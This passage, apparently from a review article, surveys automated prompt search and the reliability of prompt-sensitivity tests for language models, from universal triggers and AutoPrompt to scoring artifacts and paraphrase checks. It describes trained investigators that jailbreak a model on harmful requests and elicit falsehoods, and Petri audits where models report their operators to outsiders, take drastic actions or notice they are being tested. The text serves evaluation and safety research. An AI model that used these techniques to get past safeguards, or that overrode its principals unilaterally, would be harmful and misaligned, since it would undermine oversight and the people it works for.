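"Nobody" is a negative word, so adding it may change the correct answer, but "championship", which negates nothing, also brought all three models below 1%. Accuracy on pairs that were already contradictions fell much less, by an average of 8 to 19 points with their own best triggers. Wallace and colleagues connect this pattern to known biases in SNLI, where certain words in the second sentence are clues to the label. The search therefore found a general shortcut, and a tester who read individual errors could easily have missed how much the models relied on it.

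These were small, specialised classifiers that took no instructions, so the percentages are of historical interest and do not describe current models.

### The same search used to raise accuracy

Automatic search can find prompts that raise a model's score as well as prompts that lower it. This helps in measuring what a model can do, because a low score may be caused by the prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, point out that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. The model may fail to complete "Obama is a … by profession" but succeed with "Obama worked as a …". Their automatically generated prompts raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 31.1% to 39.6%.

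*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the trigger search for this purpose, with BERT and RoBERTa given no further training on the tasks. These models can fill in a blank in a text, so the template consists of the review, several slots for trigger tokens, and a blank.

Each class can have several label words, and its score is the sum of the probabilities the model gives those words in the blank. For example, if the label words for "positive" have probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the class scores 0.07. Shin and colleagues also automated the choice of these words. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the blank, then picked the vocabulary words that this classifier associated most strongly with each label. The chosen words may not make sense as labels. The positive set in their example contains "marvelous", but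 also "Cris" and "philanthrop".

The program then fills the trigger slots. It uses the gradient to pick the 10 or 100 tokens expected to raise the probability of the correct label most, then tests each one on a separate batch. After every round, it evaluates the current prompt on reviews not used in the search, and at the end it returns the best prompt from any round. The final accuracy is measured on another set of reviews.

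Shin and colleagues wrote one prompt by hand for comparison before they ran the search. It added "this movie was" and a blank after the review, and used "fantastic" and "terrible" as label words.

| Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% |

RoBERTa's best prompt added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review, which no person would have proposed. A tester who used only the hand-written prompt would have thought that BERT was little better than chance at recognising sentiment.

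The 19-point gap for BERT is good evidence against trusting one hand-written prompt, but weaker evidence against hand-written prompts in general. The search had up to two days on eight graphics processors, while the hand-written prompt was a single attempt. The search could also use up to five label words per class instead of one, so the trigger may not account for the whole gap. And because the search learned from labelled reviews, some of the gain may come from information about the task that the prompt supplied.

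Other tasks gave similar gains. On a balanced three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa reached 69.3%, where guessing would give 33.3%. On factual questions, the best AutoPrompt result was 43.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. These scores do not measure how well such odd prompts work when the data or model changes.

### Searching without words and searching without gradients

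Token search is awkward because it has to jump from one existing token to another. *Prompt tuning* avoids this by putting a few extra vectors in front of the input and adjusting them in small steps along the gradient, while leaving the model unchanged. The steps are short enough for the gradient to be a good guide, and the vectors don't have to match existing tokens.

These prompts can be very small. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to adapting models by training few parameters, reports that one version of Google's T5 model gained nothing from prompts longer than 20 vectors, or about 20,000 adjustable numbers. The method matched full retraining only in models with around ten billion parameters.

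A person cannot read a learned vector directly, but can look up the tokens closest to it. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that the five nearest tokens usually had related meanings and often included the names of the classes. In one set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth were on nature and science, and the prompts learned for that set had neighbours such as "science" and "technology". But the neighbours made little sense when read in order.

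More recent work has not removed this difficulty. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed two methods for learning prompts so that they rewarded readability as well as performance. In experiments on GPT-2, an old and small model, making the prompts more readable made them perform worse. Testers can use learned vectors to find out how far the input alone can push a model, but no user can type one into a chat window.

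A third kind of search needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model. One language model proposes rewrites of a prompt, a program runs each rewrite on the model under test, and another model or a fixed rule scores the results. The first model is then given the highest-scoring rewrites and generates more like them. The rewrites are usually readable because a language model wrote them.

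The disadvantage is that the search has no estimate of the effect of the thousands of changes it does not try. It also favours any prompt that the scorer overrates. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in fifty as a failure, a search over hundreds of prompts is likely to find some of these mistakes and rank them as its best results.

### Models trained to find prompts

The searches described so far start afresh for every new target. Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, instead trained a language model to do the searching. A tester gives this *investigator* a description of the desired response, and it writes a prompt meant to produce that response from a *target* model.

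In the simplest case, the desired response is an exact string. "The quick brown fox jumps" is a good prompt for "over the lazy dog", and so is an order to repeat those words. The investigator learns to maximise

R + β₁H − β₂C

R is the average log-probability that the target gives to the desired string after the investigator's prompt. H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when they vary. C is high when the target gives the prompts low probability, as it would gibberish, so subtracting C keeps them readable. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and readability count.

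Li and colleagues first give the target ordinary prompts, record its responses, and train the investigator to guess each prompt from its response. The investigator then writes several prompts for each desired response and is trained to favour those that make the response more probable. On its own, this second stage tends to produce the same trick repeatedly, such as telling the target to repeat something. Further rounds therefore penalise the kinds of prompt that earlier rounds favoured. In a test on ordinary web text, combining the rounds raised the measure of variety from 0.40 to 1.43.

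When no single string captures a behaviour, a tester writes a question about the response, and a verifier model answers it. The investigator first looks for a response that satisfies the verifier, then for a prompt that leads the target to give it. Li and colleagues used this method to elicit false statements. They took 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, and asked the verifier whether the target's response supported each one.

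With 25 prompts per misconception, the full method found at least one prompt that produced the false statement for 85.2% of misconceptions. The success rate per prompt could be much lower, since a 7% chance for each would be enough to reach that figure if every prompt had the same independent chance. Most of the success came before the optimisation, as an investigator that had only learned to guess prompts from responses already reached 81.7%. Pooling 75 prompts from three later rounds gave 93%, so variety and repeated attempts seem to have mattered more here than better individual prompts.

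The prompts are readable, so an outsider can examine what counted as a success. For the belief that a bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of someone who feels the change happening. The target, Llama-3.1 8B, continued in the same style and attributed the change to an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. A reader would probably call this fiction, not a mistaken belief. In a second prompt, the investigator asked which "visual and auditory cues" matadors use to provoke a bull, and the answer suggested that the cape's colour stimulates the bull to charge, which looks like a real error. Llama-3.1 8B was also the verifier, so a confusion that affected its answers could also affect its judgements.

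On 50 harmful requests from a standard safety test, the investigator had a 100% attack success rate against the same model, again with 25 prompts per request. Li and colleagues warn that the grader, based on GPT-4, produces some false positives.

Training of this kind is hard when the behaviour is very rare, because nearly every attempt earns a reward of zero. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound, which it describes in its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written criterion. With such a bound, a tester does not have to wait for the model to produce the behaviour. If a known set of bad responses has a total probability of 0.0001 under some prompt, the behaviour must occur at least that often.

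A Transluce talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that a separate model proposes responses that show the behaviour being sought, which gives the investigator a smoother reward. The investigator is then rewarded for raising the probability of such a response from one in a billion to one in ten million, although a hundred sampled responses would almost certainly not include one in either case.

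### Models instructed to audit

A capable language model can also look for bad behaviour without special training. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for this. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario and the behaviour to look for. A model called the auditor then talks to the target model over many turns, playing the user and inventing any documents and software the scenario needs. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.

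Petri falls between writing prompts by hand and optimising them, because its auditor pursues whatever seems promising but has no formula to maximise. People still supply the main ideas. Anthropic found current models poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on one. Petri does speed up the work. Anthropic's researchers used it to rebuild in about 15 minutes a test that had originally taken them more than an afternoon.

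In the first trial of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for safest. Petri's scores depend on how many of the seeds try to provoke the behaviour in question, so they are not failure rates. Anthropic considers comparisons between models informative but the absolute values rarely useful. Petri's companion tool, Bloom, tests one chosen behaviour in depth and reports an elicitation rate, which Anthropic defines as the share of conversations in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10.

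The scores also depend on the judge. When the same model judged a transcript twice, the two sets of scores usually correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models milder scores than the other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts before trusting the judge in a new area.

One of its investigations shows why reading the transcripts helps. Some target models, acting as autonomous agents in a fictional company, reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected four causes and varied each in a controlled test. In one version, the company was secretly dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents stated that this was harmless. Some models still tried to report it, though less often. They were evidently responding in part to the story's resemblance to one about real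 wrongdoing, which a count of reports would not have revealed. The search found the behaviour, and a controlled comparison of the kind that defenders of hand-written prompts favour helped to explain it.

### Realism and known faults

An invented scenario is useful only if the target treats it as real, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic found that the auditor's messages contained the word "curious" 233 times as often as human chat, and nearly six times as many questions.

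Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. The researchers rewrote the seed instructions to make them more plausible, and they added a model that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting before the target sees them. With both changes, Claude models said they were being tested about half as often (a median drop of 47%). But the changes did not always make the test more revealing. Several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and judging by the transcripts, some seem to have overlooked the opportunity, which now came later and among more routine material.

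A third version of Petri followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluation group (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, an add-on can now run a test with the instructions and surrounding software that the target has in real use.

Transluce has moved in the same direction. For a study of how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, it simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. Axios reports in *Study* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more lifelike. Using real patterns partly answers the complaint that automated tests use inputs nobody would type, but a simulation based on typical users is also less likely to produce the extreme inputs that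 first made search attractive.

Realistic conversations don't show how much an auditor misses. To measure that, researchers train models to have known faults. *AuditBench* (2026) uses 56 such models, according to Anthropic, and runs its investigator agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. In an earlier experiment, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with access to chat, data analysis and the target's internal workings tried to discover a hidden goal. It tended to stick to its early guesses and succeeded in only 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%, so even the pooled search missed a goal known to be there more than half the time.

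## The case that many reported failures come from the test

Testers tend to attribute a changed answer to the model, whether they write prompts by hand or search for them automatically. Sceptics point out that the test can produce the same change in four ways. The scoring may reject a correct answer, a paraphrase may ask a different question, the model may give different answers to identical text, or the tester may try many prompts and report only the worst result. Sceptics accept that models may have faults, but argue that a tester has to rule out these explanations before blaming the model.

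### Scoring that rejects correct answers

Many multiple-choice tests use log-likelihood scoring, which doesn't take into account what the model would write. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) distinguishes three versions. Symbol scoring gives the model the question with all its options and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length. Cloze scoring gives the model only one option at a time, so the model cannot compare them.

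*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains why it once made sense to score models by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. Some early models could only output probabilities for fixed labels, and others followed instructions so poorly that nobody could interpret what they wrote. Newer models can answer in text, but the answer may not begin with a letter. Even when the prompt asks for a single letter, Llama 2 starts with a space, and Gemma usually starts by repeating the word "Answer:". In these cases, a tester who looks at the first position compares the probabilities of letters that the model was unlikely to write there.

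Wang and colleagues gave MMLU questions to four open models and compared the option chosen by first-token probability with the option in the written answer. They also made four versions of each question with different typing errors and computed the entropy of the four answers, which is 0 if all four agree and 0.81 if one differs.

| Model | Mismatch between the two choices | Accuracy: first token / written | Entropy: first token / written |
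|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% / 50.8% | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% / 43.1% | 0.63 / 0.40 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% / 47.6% | 0.53 / 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% / 53.6% | 0.32 / 0.34 |

The written answers were steadier in the three models with a large mismatch, so part of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. They still varied, though. A model would get an average entropy of 0.40 if one of the four answers differed on about half of the questions. Mistral-7B usually did begin with a letter, and its written answers were no steadier. *My Answer is C* (2024) likewise found first-token scoring more sensitive to prompt format, and warns against it especially on delicate topics, where a model may decline to answer.

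Rules that search a written answer for the chosen option can fail too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own software for testing safety benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, their rule could extract a choice from only 44% of Qwen-2.5-7B's answers, and it counted the rest as wrong. If a new prompt format makes a model phrase its answers differently, accuracy measured with such a rule will change even when the model chooses the same options.

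The software also had bugs that hid changes. On two benchmarks, edits to the option labels never reached the scoring code, so the program compared each prompt with an identical copy. While fixing this kind of bug, Li, Fan and Zhuang introduced another, which made every measured effect on one benchmark exactly zero. Testers therefore have to check surprisingly stable results as carefully as surprisingly unstable ones.

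### A model judge instead of fixed rules

If the scoring causes the instability, better scoring should remove it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The others are NarrativeQA (questions about novels and film scripts), MATH (mathematical problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

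GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to make 12 templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates vary the instruction, the labels on the options (letters or numbers) and the form of the reply. One includes an instruction to write "I have chosen option" and the choice, while another just ends with "Response:".

Hua and colleagues first scored the results in the usual ways. For multiple choice, they compared the log-likelihoods of the options, but only for the open models. For NarrativeQA, they measured how many words the answer shared with the correct one, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each response matched the correct answer, given the question.

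On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation of the 12 scores, roughly their typical distance from the average, was 0.28. When the judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005 and the average accuracy was 90%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the worst templates had probably stopped log-likelihood scoring from detecting what the model knew.

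The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge, which must be a mistake. If two of 12 scores are 0.17 apart, the standard deviation is at least 0.17/√24, or about 0.035, seven times the reported figure. The paper's comparison of two judges gives standard deviations of 0.0046 and 0.0048, which agree with the reported figure and imply that no two templates differed by much more than 2 points.

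The models' rankings also became more consistent. The next table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. Each row uses the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(For NarrativeQA with the usual scoring, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.) The improvement was large on four of the benchmarks, but the rankings on GPQA were still far from stable. Swapping first with second and third with fourth in a ranking of four models gives a correlation of 0.6, and the GPQA average was lower. The figure of 0.90 that Hua and colleagues emphasise for GPQA also includes the three commercial models. Adding models that are clearly stronger than the rest raises the correlation, because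 they usually stay ahead when the template changes.

MATH is a useful control because its usual scoring already checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. The judge made almost no difference on it, which suggests that the problem is crude scoring rules rather than rule-based scoring in general. However, the MATH templates also differ less from one another. They mostly swap headings such as "Problem" and "Task", and each includes worked examples that show the model how to present its answer.

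The scoring evidently exaggerated the sensitivity of older models as well as recent ones. Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older models, which might really have been sensitive even if recent models are robust. For Llama-2-7B, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

The judge can add errors of its own. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The choice of judge changed this model's measured sensitivity by a factor of four, but it hardly mattered for the other six models.

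*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested how the wording of the judge's instructions affects its verdicts. With two equivalent instructions, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing one with a known answer. Still, a tester who replaces a rule with a judge also needs to test the judge's prompt.

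### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, for a total of 10,800 judgements. The students agreed closely with the judge overall, but less closely on NarrativeQA, where they also disagreed more with one another.

These grades are the study's best evidence on whether individual answers change, because they do not depend on log-likelihoods or a model judge. For 73% of questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, which Hua and colleagues take as further evidence that templates have little effect. But the answers to the other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once. That share was 14% on ARC-Challenge, 32% on MATH and 48% on GPQA.

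These results are compatible with a very low standard deviation. For example, a model might always get 16 of 50 questions right and 10 wrong. It might get each of the other 24 right under half of the templates, with 12 of them right under any given template. The model would then score 28 out of 50, or 56%, under every template, and the standard deviation would be zero, even though the outcome on 24 of the questions depends on the template.

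On the other hand, "changed at least once in 12" makes the instability sound worse than it would look to someone comparing two prompts. The study also reports *Fleiss' kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all the templates agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Two right-or-wrong results can disagree by chance at most half the time. The overall kappa was 0.81, so an average pair of templates disagreed on at most (1 − 0.81)/2, or about 9%, of the questions. On GPQA, where kappa was 0.67, the limit is about 16%. These limits exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, so the flip rates may have been higher.

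The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title question suggests. Scoring explains most of the variation in average accuracy on these multiple-choice tests, but it does not explain why human graders found a correct answer under one template and a wrong one under another. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for a student who asks one hard question in one particular way. Later studies that control the scoring, such as *Same Question, Different Answers*, measure how much of this instability remains.

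### Edits that change the question

Even with good scoring, a test can report false failures if its paraphrases change the correct answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. In one film review, the edits turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT labelled the new version negative, which counted as a failure, though most readers would probably agree with the label.

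Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how far they agreed that such edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". The average was 3.28 for one program, TextFooler, and 2.70 for the other. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits on changes in meaning and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

Stricter limits also exclude some harmless edits and leave the search fewer options, so it does not follow that three quarters of the original failures were false. Some failures survived the stricter limits. In one, the classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films", which a change of meaning cannot explain.

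Loose limits on edits had also distorted comparisons between the two search methods. TextFooler had the higher reported success rate, but the other program did better once both had to follow the same rules. Some of TextFooler's successes had come from being allowed to make worse edits rather than from its search method.

Other checks by people have given similar results. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of edited texts, had five people label each candidate and kept only those for which at least four chose the original label. This removed roughly nine out of ten machine-made candidates. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the average success rate after filtering was below 4%.

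*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a newer program whose edits scored well on automatic measures of quality. Human graders found that only 7% of a sample of these edits preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all the edits in the sample targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which may have pushed the program towards extreme changes, so the sample is a poor guide to machine edits in general. HotFlip's character changes, for instance, hardly affected how well people could classify news articles.

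Checking the item is not enough if the instructions around it also change. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats two prompts as variants of the same measurement only if they keep the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method the same. Some of the templates in Hua and colleagues' study fail this standard because they ask for replies in different formats. This standard seems too strict for a tester who wants to know how a model responds when ordinary users ask in their own way, but it is reasonable for one who wants to attribute a failure to the wording alone.

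### Different answers to identical text

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, it should always choose the most probable token, and many testers assume that identical prompts will then get identical answers.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst runs. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of 100 college mathematics questions. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for extracting answers had many hard-coded parts, so some of this variation may come from scoring.

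When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, its output was the same every time. They suspect that output from commercial services varies because those services process requests in shared batches, but they could not inspect the services. The human grades in Hua and colleagues' study did not separate changes between templates from changes between runs, so some of GPT-4.1-mini's changes on MATH may have had nothing to do with the templates. The changes on GPQA are harder to attribute to variation between runs, because they came from Gemma-2, an open model that a tester can run without a commercial service.

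Random variation mostly affects close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured small differences in token probabilities between repeated runs on several kinds of processor. The differences were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible for those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

A simple calculation shows how a test can mistake such variation for prompt sensitivity. Suppose a model has the same probability q of answering an item correctly under every wording. If a tester runs two wordings once each, the chance that one answer is right and the other wrong is

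q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

For q = 0.9, this is 18%, and for q = 0.5, it is 50%. The wording has no effect in either case, but a tester who ran each wording only once would report high sensitivity to wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this to a known error in experimental psychology, in which researchers treat a random sample as if it were fixed and attribute its variation to something else.

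Repeated runs make it possible to separate the causes. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in correctness into three parts:

total variance = variance from item difficulty + variance from prompts + variance between runs

With only one run per prompt, the last two parts cannot be separated, so the share attributed to the prompt is an upper bound. A practical version of the same check compares the flip rate between two prompts with the flip rate between two runs of one prompt. If both are 18%, there is no evidence that the wording matters.

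The problem affects tests of AI agents as well as quizzes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 task attempts by agents and warns that a new model's gain of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs, and sometimes increased it.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on six datasets under 24 configurations, which included paraphrases, different worked examples, changed temperatures and random added characters. No type of change stood out as especially harmful, so they suggest that all of them act as noise on tasks a model has not mastered. Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer under all 24 configurations.

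High accuracy makes some consistency inevitable, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline. A model with 96% accuracy and independent errors would answer about 38% of the items correctly all 24 times (0.96²⁴). On a set of film reviews, the models scored 95 to 97% and were consistent on 81 to 94% of the items.

This is well above the baseline, but the baseline is easy to beat because some reviews are harder than others. A model that fails on the same hard reviews every time will look consistent by this standard. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models from the same family were 1 point apart in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of the items and the other on 56%.

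Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could pay less attention to robustness, because it will improve as models become more accurate. That may be true of mild edits to easy tasks, but their study leaves out strong adversarial attacks, which are what people who optimise prompts worry about.

### The worst of many prompts

Even perfect scoring and careful paraphrases leave a problem of selection. Suppose that a tester tries 50 prompts on 100 items and that every prompt has an expected accuracy of 80%, with independent errors. No prompt is really better or worse than another. The scores still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

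√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. The lowest of 50 such scores will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst prompt will score about 80 − 2.25 × 4 = 71%. If the tester runs that prompt on fresh items, its expected score is 80% again. The 9-point "weakness" came entirely from choosing the lowest number.

More prompts make the effect larger, and more items make it smaller.

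| Prompts tried | Expected worst score, 100 items | Expected worst score, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 78% |
| 50 | 71% | 77% |
| 500 | 68% | 76% |

Scores vary less in practice than they would if errors were independent, because some items are easy under every prompt and others are hard under every prompt. If 70 of the 100 items are always right, 10 are always wrong and the other 20 each have a 50% chance of being right, the standard deviation falls to about 2.2 points and the worst of 50 prompts scores about 75%. Selection can easily explain a gap of 5 points, but not the widest gaps that FormatSpread found.

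Choosing the worst result separately for each item exaggerates failure much more. Atil and colleagues marked a question as wrong if any of ten identical runs, all using the same prompt, got it wrong. This gave GPT-4o a score of 44% on college mathematics, although its median over the ten runs was 69%. Marking a question as right if any run got it right gave 88%. The 44% combines failures from different runs and is not the score of any actual run. A tester who did the same with ten paraphrases would get a similar gap even if the wording had no effect.

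The remedy is a held-out re-test. The tester finds the worst prompt on one set of items, then runs it on items not used to choose it and reports the second score. If the accuracy stays at 71%, the prompt really is worse for the model. If it returns to about 80%, the failure came from the selection. Shin and colleagues followed the same principle when they measured AutoPrompt's final accuracy.

To check a claim about one particular item, such as a medical question that a model answers correctly until somebody adds a comma, the tester needs to run both versions of the question repeatedly. Fresh items cannot settle such a claim. If the model answered correctly nine times out of ten without the comma and once out of ten with it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the tester had picked that question from thousands, however, a second round of runs would be needed to rule chance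 out.

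## Whether answers still change when scoring and meaning are controlled

Repeated runs can test a claim about one question, but the wider dispute is about how much answers still vary once a tester has removed faulty scoring and faulty paraphrases. Hua and colleagues improved the scoring and still found answers that changed between right and wrong. Two studies from 2026 also check whether the reworded questions keep their meaning. One paraphrases questions that models answer in their own words. The other uses mainly multiple-choice questions, and its edits include typing errors and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases.

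### Free-form answers to checked paraphrases

For *Same Question, Different Answers*, researchers at the University of Maryland tested 13 models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, MATH-500 (a selection from MATH) and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The models ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1. The researchers made their paraphrases in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites a question, following a random tip (such as reordering the clauses) or adopting a tone (such as polite or casual).
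2. A program discards any rewrite whose words overlap with the original by 80% or more.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two versions ask for exactly the same information.
4. A smaller model, trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another, checks that each version follows from the other.

Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA.

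The grading was also stricter than usual. Four models labelled each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI graders. For mathematics, a program compared the final answers and treated forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equivalent. The models always chose the most probable token.

Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual labels changed more. A model's label on the original question differed from its most common label across the different wordings on up to 23% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. On up to 47% of questions, the wordings produced at least two different labels. GPT-4.1 was one of the steadier models.

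| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original wording | 38.3% | 94.0% |
| Average accuracy over the wordings | 37.4% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority label | 38.4% | 93.6% |
| Majority label differs from the original label | 13.9% | 3.1% |
| At least two labels among the wordings | 29.7% | 15.1% |

The changes on SimpleQA almost cancelled out. When the majority label replaced the original one, GPT-4.1 lost about 45 correct answers and gained about 46, which together make up 8.8% of the 1,040 questions. On about another 5%, the label changed between wrong and not attempted.

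For weaker models, changes of that kind account for nearly all the instability on SimpleQA. Qwen3-1.7B had conflicting labels on 47% of the questions, but it answered only 2.4% of them correctly under any wording, so the phrasing mostly affected whether it guessed. GPT-4.1-mini's label changed on only 6.9% of SimpleQA questions, half as many as GPT-4.1's, but it answered about 80% of them incorrectly.

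The study's figures for whole sets of wordings need some caution. It gives two values, 70.0% and 87.2%, for the share of GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 solved under every wording. The higher value cannot be right. GPT-4.1 solved 96.5% of the problems under at least one wording, so 87.2% would mean only 9.3% had mixed results. But on average, 5.3% of its results for each problem differed from the majority result. At most half of a problem's results can differ from the majority, so at least 10.6% of the problems must have had mixed results. The lower value implies that 26.5% did, which is possible but well above the 15.1% in the table.

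### What faulty paraphrases could explain

The chance that a set contains at least one faulty paraphrase rises quickly with the size of the set. If a share e of paraphrases is faulty and the faults fall at random, then for a set of k paraphrases

chance of at least one fault = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

GSM8K problems had 8.44 paraphrases each on average, which gives the following values.

| Share of paraphrases that are faulty | Share of sets with at least one |
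|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 7.6% | 49% |

The last row assumes that the checks were wrong on every GSM8K pair where people disagreed with them, which would mean that half of the sets contain a faulty paraphrase. Even a 2% fault rate among paraphrases would be enough to produce GPT-4.1's 15% of sets with conflicting labels, if each faulty paraphrase changed the result. This is a worst case, because some faults would leave the answer unchanged and several might come from the same awkward problem. Still, the set-level figure for a strong model on GSM8K is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

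The accuracy figures also suggest that some paraphrases were faulty. For all 13 models, average accuracy across the wordings of GSM8K problems was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the originals, although the original scores ranged from 63 to 95%. If one paraphrase in twenty dropped or altered a number, even a perfect model would lose about 5 points of average accuracy but almost nothing by majority vote. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points on average and 0.4 by majority vote. However, a model that really failed on an occasional wording would produce the same pattern, so these figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

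The researchers repeated the GSM8K test but required a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase too. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The next table shows how often the majority label differed from the original label before and after they added the second judge.

| Model | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
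| Llama-3-8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

They conclude that the instability does not depend on how strict the checks are. This holds for the weaker models, but stricter checks removed between a quarter and a half of the instability in the three OpenAI models in the table. The numbers are small (GPT-4.1 went from about 30 unstable problems to about 20), but they fit the idea that faulty paraphrases cause a larger share of the changes in a model that makes few mistakes of its own.

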